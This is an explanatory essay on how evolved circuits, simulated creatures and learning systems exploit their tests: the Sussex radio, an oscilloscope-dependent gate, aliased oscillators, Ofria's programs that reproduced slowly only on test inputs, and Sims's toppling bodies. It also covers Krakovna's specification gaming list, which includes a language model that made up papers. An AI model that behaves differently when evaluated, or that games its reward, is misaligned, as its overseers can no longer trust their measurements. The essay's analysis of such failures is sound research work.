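An oscillator's amplitude grows until its amplifier saturates and supplies only enough energy to replace what is lost in each cycle. The amplifier therefore sets the output's power, and the tone sets only its frequency. *Injection Locking of Optoelectronic Oscillators with Large Delay* (2021) identifies this gain control as the mechanism of locking. Razavi similarly points out that a perfectly linear circuit cannot lock, because its response to a tone would add to its existing output.

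Suppose the oscillation has a power of 1, the input tone a power of 0.01 and the remaining noise a power of 0.01. A converter that passed the tone unchanged would have an SNR of 0 dB. An oscillator locked to the tone puts all its power into the signal bin, which gives an SNR of 20 dB. If the same oscillator ran unlocked, a few hertz away, its power would count as noise. Only the original tone would be in the signal bin, and the SNR would be about −20 dB. Locking therefore raises the measured SNR by about 40 dB, though no more information about the input reaches the output.

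Locking also makes the oscillation steadier. The phase of an oscillator on its own wanders slowly, and this phase noise spreads the oscillator's power around the main frequency. A locked oscillator receives a small timing correction in every cycle, so the wandering cannot build up and more of the power stays in the signal bin.

### Removing, weakening and doubling the tone

With no input, a true converter should not produce a peak at the test frequency. The example oscillator would keep running at almost full strength, but at its own 1,000 Hz. When Mayr and Schüffny tested without an input, they found roughly shaped noise with "certain spurious elements" and reported no lasting strong oscillation, which fits the simple oscillator poorly. But the oscillation may have needed the tone to start it, in which case its absence without an input would be weak evidence that the circuit converts the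 signal properly. The spurious elements are also inconclusive, because even an ordinary first-order modulator produces tones of its own when its input is constant.

Lowering the input by 20 dB is more informative. In a converter that works properly, the signal power falls by 20 dB while the noise stays about the same, so the SNR also falls by about 20 dB. *Mapping High-Performance RNNs to In-Memory Neuromorphic Chips* (Nair and Indiveri, 2019) reports this kind of dependence in a simulated spiking converter, where the ratio of signal to distortion rose with the logarithm of the input amplitude, then dropped suddenly when the input became too large for the feedback. The test should therefore begin below overload, where a weaker input cannot improve the result.

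Cutting the tone to a tenth of its amplitude hardly changes a locked oscillator's peak. In the example, the tone adds at most a tenth to the oscillator's amplitude, so the peak falls by less than 1 dB. The SNR also hardly changes if most of the noise comes from sources other than phase noise. If phase noise dominates, the SNR can fall by about 10 dB, because the weaker tone corrects phase errors a tenth as fast and their power grows tenfold. Recording the peak's height along with the SNR avoids this ambiguity.

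The lock range shrinks in proportion to the tone's amplitude, so a 20 dB reduction narrows it from 5 Hz to 0.5 Hz either side. If the detuning is 3 Hz, the lock fails once the tone's amplitude falls by 40 percent (4.4 dB), a threshold that a true converter does not have. The oscillation then drifts back towards its own frequency, and the SNR collapses in any record long enough to separate the two frequencies.

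Spiking neurons can have a different kind of flat stretch. In the memory model of *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory*, a neuron locked to an outside rhythm fires the same number of spikes per cycle over a range of steady inputs, then jumps to another number. A slowly rising input would reveal these steps, just as a similar input revealed the shuffled weights in the later Dresden converter.

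Applying two tones at once tests the linearity that Razavi's argument relies on. Given equal tones at 800 and 1,000 Hz, a good converter produces two equal peaks. The example oscillator locks to the 1,000 Hz tone. The other tone, 200 Hz away and again a tenth as strong as the oscillation, only shifts the phase back and forth by about 5/200 = 0.025 radians. This creates a line at 800 Hz with an amplitude of 0.0125 relative to the main peak, or 38 dB below it, and an equal line at 1,200 Hz. A slightly nonlinear converter may also produce a line at 1,200 Hz, but it would not lose most of the 800 Hz tone.

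### Telling phase noise from spectral leakage

The skirts of the 900 Hz peak are the main evidence for a lock, and phase noise explains them well. In a locked oscillator, the correction suppresses slow phase errors but has little effect on errors that change faster than the lock range. The skirts are therefore flattest near the peak and start to fall about one lock range away from it, which is 5 Hz in the example. Injection pulling explains the skirts less well because it puts most of the extra power on one side of the peak.

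Leakage, the rival explanation, occurs because a Fourier transform treats the record as if it repeated forever, so a tone that stops partway through a cycle creates a jump where the end meets the beginning. Whether the 900 Hz tone leaked depends on the length of the record, which Mayr and Schüffny do not give. The tone would not leak in a 100-millisecond record, which holds exactly 90 cycles, but it would in a record of 16,384 samples taken every 10 microseconds, which holds 147.46 cycles.

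A longer record separates leakage from phase noise. If the record is ten times as long, leakage at a given distance in hertz from the peak falls by about 20 dB without a window and about 60 dB with a Hann window. Phase noise falls by only 10 dB, because it has a fixed power per hertz and each bin is a tenth as wide. Without a window, for example, a tone halfway between two bins leaks into a bin 105 Hz away at about −30 dB in a 0.1-second record and about −50 dB in a 1-second record.

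A quicker check is to run a computer-generated sine wave of the same frequency through the same analysis, since any skirts on its peak must be leakage. This check is also relevant to the earlier neuromorphic chip, where Mayr and Schüffny suspected a lock because the chip's simulated spectrum strongly resembled their own.

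## Circuits that exploit their surroundings or the measuring instrument

If Mayr and Schüffny's diagnosis is right, their locked networks generated the oscillation that gave them high scores. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which "oscillators" scored well without generating an oscillation, by amplifying radio signals, apparently from nearby computers.

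The experiment used intrinsic evolution, in which the apparatus builds and measures each candidate circuit in real hardware, so it needs no model of the components. But anything physical that affects the measurement can affect the score, whether it is in the circuit, the room or the test equipment.

### The evolved radio

The test platform, called the evolvable motherboard, is a matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches that can join the pins of plug-in components in any combination. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) puts the number of possible circuits at 10⁴²⁰. A computer sets the switches for each candidate in less than a millisecond and then measures the output. The switches are also semiconductor devices, and a closed switch acts as a resistor of at least 50 ohms with a little capacitance and inductance, so the wiring also affects how the circuit behaves.

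The task was to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors. Designers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, because oscillation requires precise operating voltages. In preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation, the search made no progress, so Layzell rewarded any output amplitude, even if the output was just noise. This was reasonable because an oscillator is an amplifier that feeds its own input, and a circuit that amplifies something is probably closer to the goal than one with no output.

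The fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just a for anything slower. Here a is the output's average amplitude and f its average frequency over 20 readings, taken 100 microseconds apart, so the whole test lasted 2 milliseconds. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target and shrinks by one hertz for every hertz of error. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest, f_min/f_max, is 1 for a steady frequency and smaller for a wandering one. The constant k converts hertz to volts, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 V. The limit of 60 Hz kept mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain, from earning anything for its frequency.

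If a is also in volts, the formula gives these scores for some invented outputs:

| Output | Amplitude | Frequency readings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True oscillation | 0.10 V | steady at 25 kHz | 3.10 |
| Amplified interference | 0.03 V | steady at 24 kHz | 2.91 |
| Noise | 0.10 V | 10 to 40 kHz, average 25 kHz | 0.85 |
| Mains hum | 0.50 V | steady at 50 Hz | 0.50 |

Interference that stays steady for 2 milliseconds therefore scores almost as well as a real oscillator. Bird and Layzell attribute the radio to the reward for amplitude, which does explain how amplifiers could take over a population. By this calculation, however, amplitude contributed very little to the radio's score, and most of it came from the frequency term, which rewards any steady reading as if it were oscillation.

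Ten of 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 mV. They were the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequency, and it remains unclear how they work. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. A simulation of the circuit that included all the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected did not oscillate.

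Some other circuits had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only about 10 to 50 mV and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The frequency-to-voltage converter used to measure frequency during evolution responds to signals above 10 mV, so some of these outputs were barely strong enough to register. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits had amplified radio signals that were stable enough over the 2-millisecond test to score well.

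A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial and led to an open switch, with an impedance of at least 100 megohms, which served as the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the steady part of the output voltage also rose when somebody brought a hand close, and it stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth. A circuit can react like this to a charged body only if its input hardly drains the charge.

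The hand test confirms that the inputs were extremely sensitive, but it does not identify the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell attribute it to nearby PCs but report no trial with the computers switched off or the board inside a metal screen. Their explanation is still plausible, since the circuits had both an aerial and an amplifier. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) gives a simpler version, in which a single circuit passed a computer's hum straight through to the oscilloscope. It omits the fluctuating frequency, which was one of the signs that revealed what the circuits were doing.

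### Circuits that depended on the laboratory equipment

The oscilloscope had itself caused trouble in an earlier experiment, in which Layzell evolved a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. The test looked careful. It applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order and measured the output five times for each, with random delays in between. The score was

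fitness = (1/5) · (sum of the outputs for low inputs − sum of the outputs for high inputs)

with the outputs in millivolts. With a supply of 2.8 V, a perfect gate would score 140,000. One run made no real progress for about 2,000 generations, then found a circuit that worked slightly and improved it to about 133,000 within another 50 generations or so.

This circuit did not use the 0 V supply line, and without some path to 0 V it should not have worked. The path ran through the 10-megohm input impedance of the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell add that a simulated version worked when a resistor replaced the oscilloscope.

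The scores came from a separate converter card, so the oscilloscope was only for observation. Anyone who used it to check the gate would have seen near-perfect behaviour, because connecting it supplied the missing component. Other common checks would also have missed the problem. The gate scored almost the same when Layzell replaced the transistors, so it did not rely on peculiarities of the original ones.

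The NOT gate was a much milder case than the radio. It did invert its input, and judging by the simulation, a permanent 10-megohm resistor would have made it a legitimate if odd design. In a later run with ten transistors and a different encoding of the connections, evolution produced a NOT gate that worked without the oscilloscope.

Some of the true 25 kHz oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Bird and Layzell found that the circuits did not need the iron. When they set up the circuit afresh, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if they set the same switches in a different order.

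They suspect that the oscillation could start only from a particular initial condition, such as a charge that built up when the switches closed in the original sequence. The small disturbance from unplugging the iron presumably stopped the oscillation, and the running circuit could not restart it. A test that always sets the switches in the same order cannot reveal this dependence.

Reusing one piece of hardware for every candidate creates a similar risk. In *Evolving circuits in seconds*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2002) describe a system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that tested about 100,000 circuits on a single chip in tens to hundreds of seconds, or at most a few milliseconds each. They report transient and memory effects that made some solutions unstable. At such speeds, a circuit may still be running on charge left by the previous candidate, and so get a score it could not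 earn alone.

Circuits can even come to depend on a defect in the apparatus. Jason Lohn, who headed a research group on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that researchers in some experiments had accidentally powered circuits through a faulty wire, and that repairing the wire often disabled many of the most promising circuits.

A simulation can show whether a circuit depends on its hardware. Mrazek and Vasicek describe earlier work by Trefzer, who evolved logic gates on a reconfigurable array of transistors. Many of the gates relied on properties of the array, and about half failed in an analogue simulation. But the genuine Sussex oscillators also failed in simulation, even though they oscillated in hardware. A circuit that fails in simulation depends on something the model leaves out, but it may still work on the hardware where it evolved.

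### The radio as a new sensor

Bird and Layzell were interested in the radio more as an example of how a new sense can arise than as a failed oscillator. In nature, sense organs often evolve from parts that had other uses. For example, small bones in the mammalian middle ear descend from a bone that once supported the gills of fish and later helped to hold up the jaw. Most experiments on the evolution of sensors cannot reproduce such a change, because the experimenter decides beforehand which stimuli exist and how the sensors respond to them, and evolution can only choose among these options. In the Sussex experiment, the circuits evolved to pick up radio waves even though nobody had specified them as a stimulus.

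Bird and Layzell name three conditions for a device that can develop its own sensors. It must exist in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed functions, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. They know of only one earlier example, which the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. When the device did what Pask wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained one to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Other devices came to respond to magnetism or acidity.

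The comparison with Pask's device slightly overstates what the radio achieved. Pask rewarded his device for telling sounds apart, so he wanted it to be sensitive to sound. The Sussex circuits earned their scores for a steady output near 25 kHz, and they would have scored the same if the radio waves had carried no information. Poorly shielded amplifiers pick up interference in many laboratories, where engineers treat it as a fault. Unusually, selection here kept the circuits with this fault and bred new ones from them.

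The argument about simulation is stronger. A simulated circuit board cannot become a radio unless the programmer has included radio waves. Bird and Layzell also acknowledge that circuits evolved with this freedom may not work outside the laboratory they adapted to, and compare them to organisms that specialise in an unvarying habitat. Tighter constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out discoveries such as the radio, which matters little to someone who needs a 25 kHz oscillator. Bird told Salon that he saw the radio as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment. Layzell said his reaction was "a mixture of respect and humor".

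### Fast oscillators that look slow

The Sussex group put a frequency-to-voltage converter between the circuit and the computer partly to avoid aliasing, the error by which a signal sampled too slowly looks like one of a different frequency. Three years earlier, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous, 1999) had reported aliasing in circuits evolved on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose many small logic blocks can be rewired by loading a new configuration file. The circuits met the fitness goal, closely approximating the target frequencies, by aliasing a harmonic (a whole multiple) of the target.

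Suppose the target is 1 kHz and the computer reads the output 10,000 times per second. A 1 kHz square wave advances by a tenth of a cycle between readings, so the computer records five highs, then five lows, and so on. An 11 kHz square wave advances by 1.1 cycles, but the readings don't show the complete cycle, so they follow the same pattern. A 9 kHz square wave advances by 0.9 cycles, which looks the same as going back a tenth, so it also produces runs of five.

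In general, a frequency f looks like the target frequency f_t if

f = m · f_s ± f_t

where f_s is the sampling rate and m any whole number. If the sampling rate is itself N times the target, this becomes

f = (mN ± 1) · f_t

and every alias is a harmonic of the target. In the example N is 10, so the 9th, 11th, 19th and 21st harmonics all pass for 1 kHz, as do many higher ones.

On an FPGA these high frequencies are much easier to reach than the target. Layzell gives the delay of a logic gate on one such chip as about a nanosecond, so a short loop of gates oscillates at many megahertz. Producing a slow oscillation takes some additional mechanism. Layzell describes a simulated circuit in which two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency combined to produce a slow beat at 4 kHz. An aliased oscillator needs only one fast oscillation, because the computer's sampling clock provides the other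 and the slow beat appears only in the readings.

Aliasing also makes the result fragile. If a change in temperature shifts an 11 kHz oscillator by 1 percent, or 110 Hz, the reading moves from 1,000 to 1,110 Hz, an error of 11 percent. For an oscillator at 10.001 MHz, which is also read as 1 kHz, a drift of only one part in 100,000 would produce an error of 10 percent. *Evolving oscillators in silico* reports that the evolved frequencies were sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon. Aliasing could be one reason, although evolved circuits on such chips often drift without it.

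### Scores that depend on sampling and counting

The early FPGA experiments relied on a chip family with a published configuration format, and this line of research almost stopped after the manufacturer discontinued those chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) resumed it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, using the Lattice iCE40, an inexpensive modern FPGA whose format other engineers had reverse-engineered. Their circuits used up to 96 logic blocks and had no clock to keep the signals in step.

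They began with a simple task, to evolve an output with a large amplitude. A microcontroller took 500 readings x₁, x₂ and so on, and the score was

fitness = Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁| / 500

This formula measures how much the output changes from one reading to the next, not its amplitude. If the full voltage range is 1, a signal that crosses the whole range between consecutive readings scores 1. A square wave of the same size that switches once every 50 readings scores 1/50. A signal a tenth as large that alternates at every reading scores 1/10, five times as much as the square wave.

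Whitley and colleagues knew this and note that the score is highest when the output matches the phase and frequency of the sampling at maximum amplitude. More precisely, the output should complete half a cycle between readings. A full-size signal that completes exactly one cycle between readings gives the same reading every time and scores zero. The flaw mattered little here, because the task was only meant to show that evolution worked on the new chip. After 100 generations the output had grown considerably but had not become the very fast triangle wave that would score highest.

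A pulse oscillator, evolved to produce a chosen number of pulses per second, turned out worse. The microcontroller counted a pulse whenever the output rose through 2.0 V, and it counted for one second. The score was

fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the desired number of pulses and n the number counted. The best score climbed to a quarter of the maximum over 70 generations and reached the maximum about five generations later. The leap looks dramatic on a graph, but a score of 0.25 corresponds to an error of four pulses and a score of 1 to an error of one. The final improvement was thus about three pulses in a second.

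An oscilloscope showed that the best circuit's output stayed high except for irregular dips below 2.0 V. The microcontroller counted a pulse each time the voltage recovered. In repeated measurements, the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz, an error that scores 0.01 under the formula.

Whitley and colleagues present the circuit as a reproduction of an earlier millisecond oscillator, which implies a target of about 1,000 pulses per second. A source emitting pulses at random at that average rate would have a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, in its counts per second. A deviation of 100 would be rare but not extraordinary. The reported range is therefore only a little wider than expected from a source with no rhythm.

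Whitley and colleagues mention several possible explanations, including the small size of the chip's components, the steepness of the score near the target and a test period too short to enforce regular pulses. But a longer test would not be enough. The formula uses only the total number of pulses, so 1,000 pulses in the first half of the test earn the same score as 1,000 evenly spaced ones. The Sussex formula included a penalty for an unsteady frequency, but applied it to only 2 milliseconds of output. Combining that penalty with the one-second test would have addressed both problems, at least for variations within a second.

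### The same circuit on other chips

Whitley and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on a particular chip. They first designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring in which each logic block drives the next, and loaded it onto four FPGAs of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the four chips, a spread of about 6 percent. Ordinary manufacturing differences seem enough to explain the spread.

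The evolved pulse oscillator performed much worse on other chips than on its own. It produced no measurable output on two of them, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a higher gain. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. At 7°C the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed nearly to its normal operating temperature. In both cases the usual behaviour then returned.

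These tests involved one evolved circuit and three other chips, so they are weak evidence of how often such circuits fail to transfer. But differences between chips that changed the hand-designed ring's frequency by a few percent stopped the evolved circuit or multiplied its frequency. The evolved circuit must have been much more sensitive to some property of its own chip than the ring was.

The circuit's dependence on its chip and temperature differs from the irregular pulses, which were a defect even on the chip where the circuit had evolved. On that chip, at its usual temperature, the circuit kept producing the same sort of output. But a score from one chip does not measure performance on another, and the fitness function did not reward portability.

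This experiment left little time to test each candidate more thoroughly. Loading a configuration took about 3.5 seconds, so a population of 50 over 100 generations needed almost five hours for loading alone. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, published in 2022, describes a set-up that performs over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Its circuit, also on an iCE40, distinguishes between two tones, repeating a well-known experiment by Adrian Thompson at Sussex. The same speed-up applied to the 3.5-second loading time would reduce it to about 27 milliseconds, and the five hours to little more than two minutes. Researchers could use the time saved to run longer tests, or to test on several chips or at several temperatures. Whitley returned to the subject in a 2024 doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution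 of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*.

### Tests that end too soon

A 2-millisecond test was too short to reveal that the radio's frequency wandered. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues describe the same problem with logic gates that they evolved from individual transistors. They ran these tests in a circuit simulator, so neither radio interference nor an oscilloscope could have caused it. They call circuits "transient solutions" if they behave correctly on the timescale of the test but incorrectly on a longer one.

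Stoica and colleagues explain that several of their circuits worked only if the inputs switched faster than stored charge could drain away. One was a NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high. It worked when the inputs changed within microseconds but gave wrong outputs when they changed over seconds.

As an invented but realistic example, suppose that a point in the circuit has a capacitance of 1 picofarad and leaks through a resistance of 100 gigaohms. Its voltage falls to about 37 percent of its starting value in 0.1 seconds, the product of the capacitance and the resistance. During a 10-microsecond test it falls by only 0.01 percent, so the point seems to hold a stable logic level, but after one second almost no voltage remains. A properly designed gate maintains its level by keeping its output connected to one of the supply lines, whereas this circuit only stores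 a voltage that it received earlier.

The order of the inputs can also hide a fault. Stoica and colleagues evolved an OR gate by applying the four input combinations in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The correct outputs are low, high, high, high, so the output had to rise once but never had to fall. When the researchers later tried the other transitions, the output fell very slowly. Their improved test has seven steps and returns to 00 after every other combination, so the output must rise three times and fall three times.

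A gate can also pass because the test connects it to a load that is easy to drive. An AND gate from an earlier experiment worked properly when it drove a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage deteriorated when it drove a copy of itself. Evolution had connected the inputs to transistor terminals that draw current, so each gate drew current from the one driving it. The load was in effect part of the circuit, as the oscilloscope was for the NOT gate. Žaloudek and Sekanina list all three faults (poor transient response, weak driving ability and wrong operation at other timescales) as typical problems of evolved gates.

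Human designers take it for granted that a logic gate should work with slow inputs as well as fast ones, so they rarely write this down, and the fitness function then omits it. Stoica and colleagues found that testing only slowly has the opposite drawback of producing slow gates. For a gate that can act as either NAND or NOR, depending on the supply voltage, they extended the simulated test to 1.5 seconds and applied all the input transitions that should change the output. The resulting circuit, evolved for operation at 1 kHz, also worked at 1 MHz with a light load. They had it manufactured, and the chip's behaviour agreed well with the simulation.

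The longer test only extends the time a circuit must hold its charge to pass. One that could hold it for a minute would still pass a 1.5-second test. Calculating the voltages after all the charge has settled would catch such a circuit, but only if somebody had thought to include that calculation in the score.

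## Simulated organisms and bodies that exploit the test environment

Stoica and colleagues evolved their short-lived logic gates in a circuit simulator. In a simulation, a program supplies everything a candidate encounters, such as the floor it walks on, the water it swims in and the inputs it receives. A mistake in that program or an accidental pattern in the test can raise a candidate's score, as interference did at Sussex.

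### Two catalogues of cases

Most of the well-known cases come from two collections. For decades, researchers who evolve simulated organisms and machines told each other such stories in person but rarely published them. To preserve these stories, Lehman, Clune and colleagues compiled *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts come from people who took part in the experiments. The collection appeared online in March 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. About half of it concerns artefacts and exploited bugs, and the rest describes unexpected good designs and resemblances to biology.

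Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, started the other collection in April 2018 with about 30 examples, by merging several existing lists and inviting submissions through an online form. It covers specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They put the number of examples at around 60. An undated copy of the list, called *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and a later one, filed under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. Of those 69, 26 involve evolution, and most of the others involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

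The exact total means little, because it depends on what counts as gaming. One newer entry, a language model that made up scientific papers when it was supposed to help scientists write them, looks more like a failure than a loophole.

Neither collection contains the Dresden network that locked onto its test tone. The nearest entry in Krakovna's list is the evolved radio. Mayr and Schüffny had reported the Dresden network as a setback on the way to working converters, and Mayr's dissertation left it out. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one they ran. An artefact that turned up in all 20 trials could therefore go unlisted for years, and there are probably many more like it.

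The two collections also overlap. Of the 62 entries in the older copy, 14 credit Lehman and colleagues, and three more describe cases also in their collection, so a story that appears in both has usually not been checked a second time.

Retelling introduces errors as well. In the arcade game Q*bert, an evolved player repeatedly jumped off the edge of the platform and lured an enemy into following it. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include members of the team that ran the experiment, this worked because a bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. In Krakovna's list, it worked because the points earned an extra life. The later copy also has an entry about simulated creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves, but its description is of a different case, in which creatures ate their own young.

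Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. It may well be, but the stories cannot show this because they asked for surprises and did not ask how many experiments went as planned. They suggest surveying researchers to find out. Artefacts that nobody noticed do the most damage, and they cannot appear in either collection. The anecdotes are good evidence that a particular mechanism can occur, but the Dresden and Sussex experiments give a better idea of frequency because they report the number of runs.

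### Organisms that copied themselves slowly only during the test

The case most like the locked network comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. His "organisms" were short computer programs that copied themselves inside a larger program, with occasional copying errors as mutations. There was no target design, and programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants. The system ran a program's code faster if the program performed certain computing tasks on numbers it received as inputs.

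To study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Copying rates in the population stayed level at first, as intended, but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to copy themselves quickly except when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce in the test.

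Programs can evolve this behaviour without any notion of being in a test. The system deleted every mutant that copied itself faster both inside and outside the test, so the only fast ones left were those that were fast only outside it. The measurements were accurate, because those programs did copy themselves slowly on the test inputs. Ofria noticed the problem only because he was also tracking copying rates in the main population, where the inputs varied.

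He first tried giving the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. That helped, but the rates kept rising. The programs now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so a mutant could pass the test if it happened not to perform them during it.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a mutant performs a task half the time, and the task doubles its copying speed. Half of these mutants fail the test and disappear. The survivors copy themselves 1.5 times as fast as ordinary programs on average. Their exact copies are never tested, because the system examines only new mutants. If ordinary programs double in number every hour, the survivors double every 40 minutes. They start out half as numerous, catch up after two hours, and stay ahead from then on.

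Ofria finally succeeded by abandoning the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's random inputs, like Mayr and Schüffny's random test frequencies, ruled out only the simplest way of passing.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks can learn something new without forgetting what they already know. They showed simulated animals a series of edible and poisonous objects, and rewarded or punished them for eating. To make sure the animals had to learn, the researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation. Some of the networks that evolved performed very well even though they had almost no internal connections and used little of their sensory input.

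The mushrooms always alternated between food and poison. A network could therefore do well by eating and abstaining in turn, guided only by its last reward, without identifying any of them. The same rule would be right only half the time if equal numbers of each came in random order. The researchers had randomised which mushrooms were poisonous but not their order, and randomising the order solved the problem. The clue was in the design, because a network that cannot see the mushrooms should not be able to tell them apart.

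### Bodies that scored by falling over

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that turned their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl. The score was a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

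When an evenly built tower of height h metres falls flat, its centre moves sideways by h/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20 metres per second, so a 10-metre tower scores 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre tower scores twice as much. A taller body also evolves much more easily than the coordination of several joints. Sims removed the towers' advantage by letting each creature fall and settle before measurement began.

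Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then switched to measuring the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower would score nothing.

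Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well as before, and they were extremely tall. When Krcah watched them move, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot upward so that the block that had been lowest was now near the top. Judged by score alone, this could have passed for a breakthrough in jumping. A pole of roughly 70 cm would be enough for a tenfold gain over a 7 cm jump.

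Both of Krcah's scores rewarded tall bodies. The revised score relied on the block that started lowest staying lowest, which is true of a jumping animal but not of a somersaulting one. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have avoided this, because in a somersault the head stays close to the ground while the foot goes up.

The same assumption caused a problem in a reinforcement-learning experiment described by Krakovna and colleagues. A robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

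None of these results came from an error in the simulator. A real tower also falls over, so a more accurate model of gravity would have given the same result.

### Energy from errors in the physics

Other creatures depended on errors in the simulated physics. When Sims evolved swimmers, some moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in small time steps using the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The resulting error is negligible for slow movements but builds up for fast ones.

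A weight on a spring, the standard textbook case, shows how quickly. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, the Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ω · Δt)²

The true value is 1, since nothing adds energy. With ω · Δt = 0.01, the weight's energy grows by about 10 percent in 1,000 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows by 1 percent per step and reaches about 21,000 times its starting value after 1,000 steps. Drag in the simulated water would have absorbed some of the surplus in Sims's experiment, but this faster growth at higher frequencies explains why the exploit was a twitch rather than a slow stroke.

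Sims's jumpers exploited a separate bug in the collision routine, which threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Once he had fixed these errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a subtler problem in 2013 with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. Evolution then reduced the robots to a handful of cells. During the longer steps, the bottom cells could pass into the floor before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

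The energy came from the overlap between the cells and the floor. Simulators commonly treat the floor as a stiff spring, which stores energy in proportion to the square of how far an object sinks into it. A real object slows down as it compresses the spring and gets back at most the energy it put in. A simulated cell that is above the floor at one time step and inside it at the next hasn't slowed down, so the floor pushes it out with energy it never put in. A time step ten times as long lets the cell sink up to ten times as deep and gain up to a hundred times as much energy.

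By losing cells, these robots made the simulation of their own bodies less accurate, so a robot's design partly determined how strict its test was. In response, the researchers added damping at the floor, raised the minimum size and changed how the program calculated the time step.

### An aircraft brake that made the force overflow

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for stopping aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. It should stop the aircraft quickly but gently, so lower simulated stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot earned a better score.

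Feldt expected the search to take many generations, so he became suspicious when it produced almost perfect controllers nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, then traced the fault to how the simulator calculated the force at the moment when the hook catches the cable. A force too large for the computer to store could be recorded as zero. Zero force meant no stress and a perfect score, so the best-rated controllers were those that would have torn the aircraft apart.

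A 16-bit counter in a computer holds values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest value returns it to 0. A force of 65,536 units would therefore register as 0 and earn a perfect score, while a force of 65,530 would earn a terrible one.

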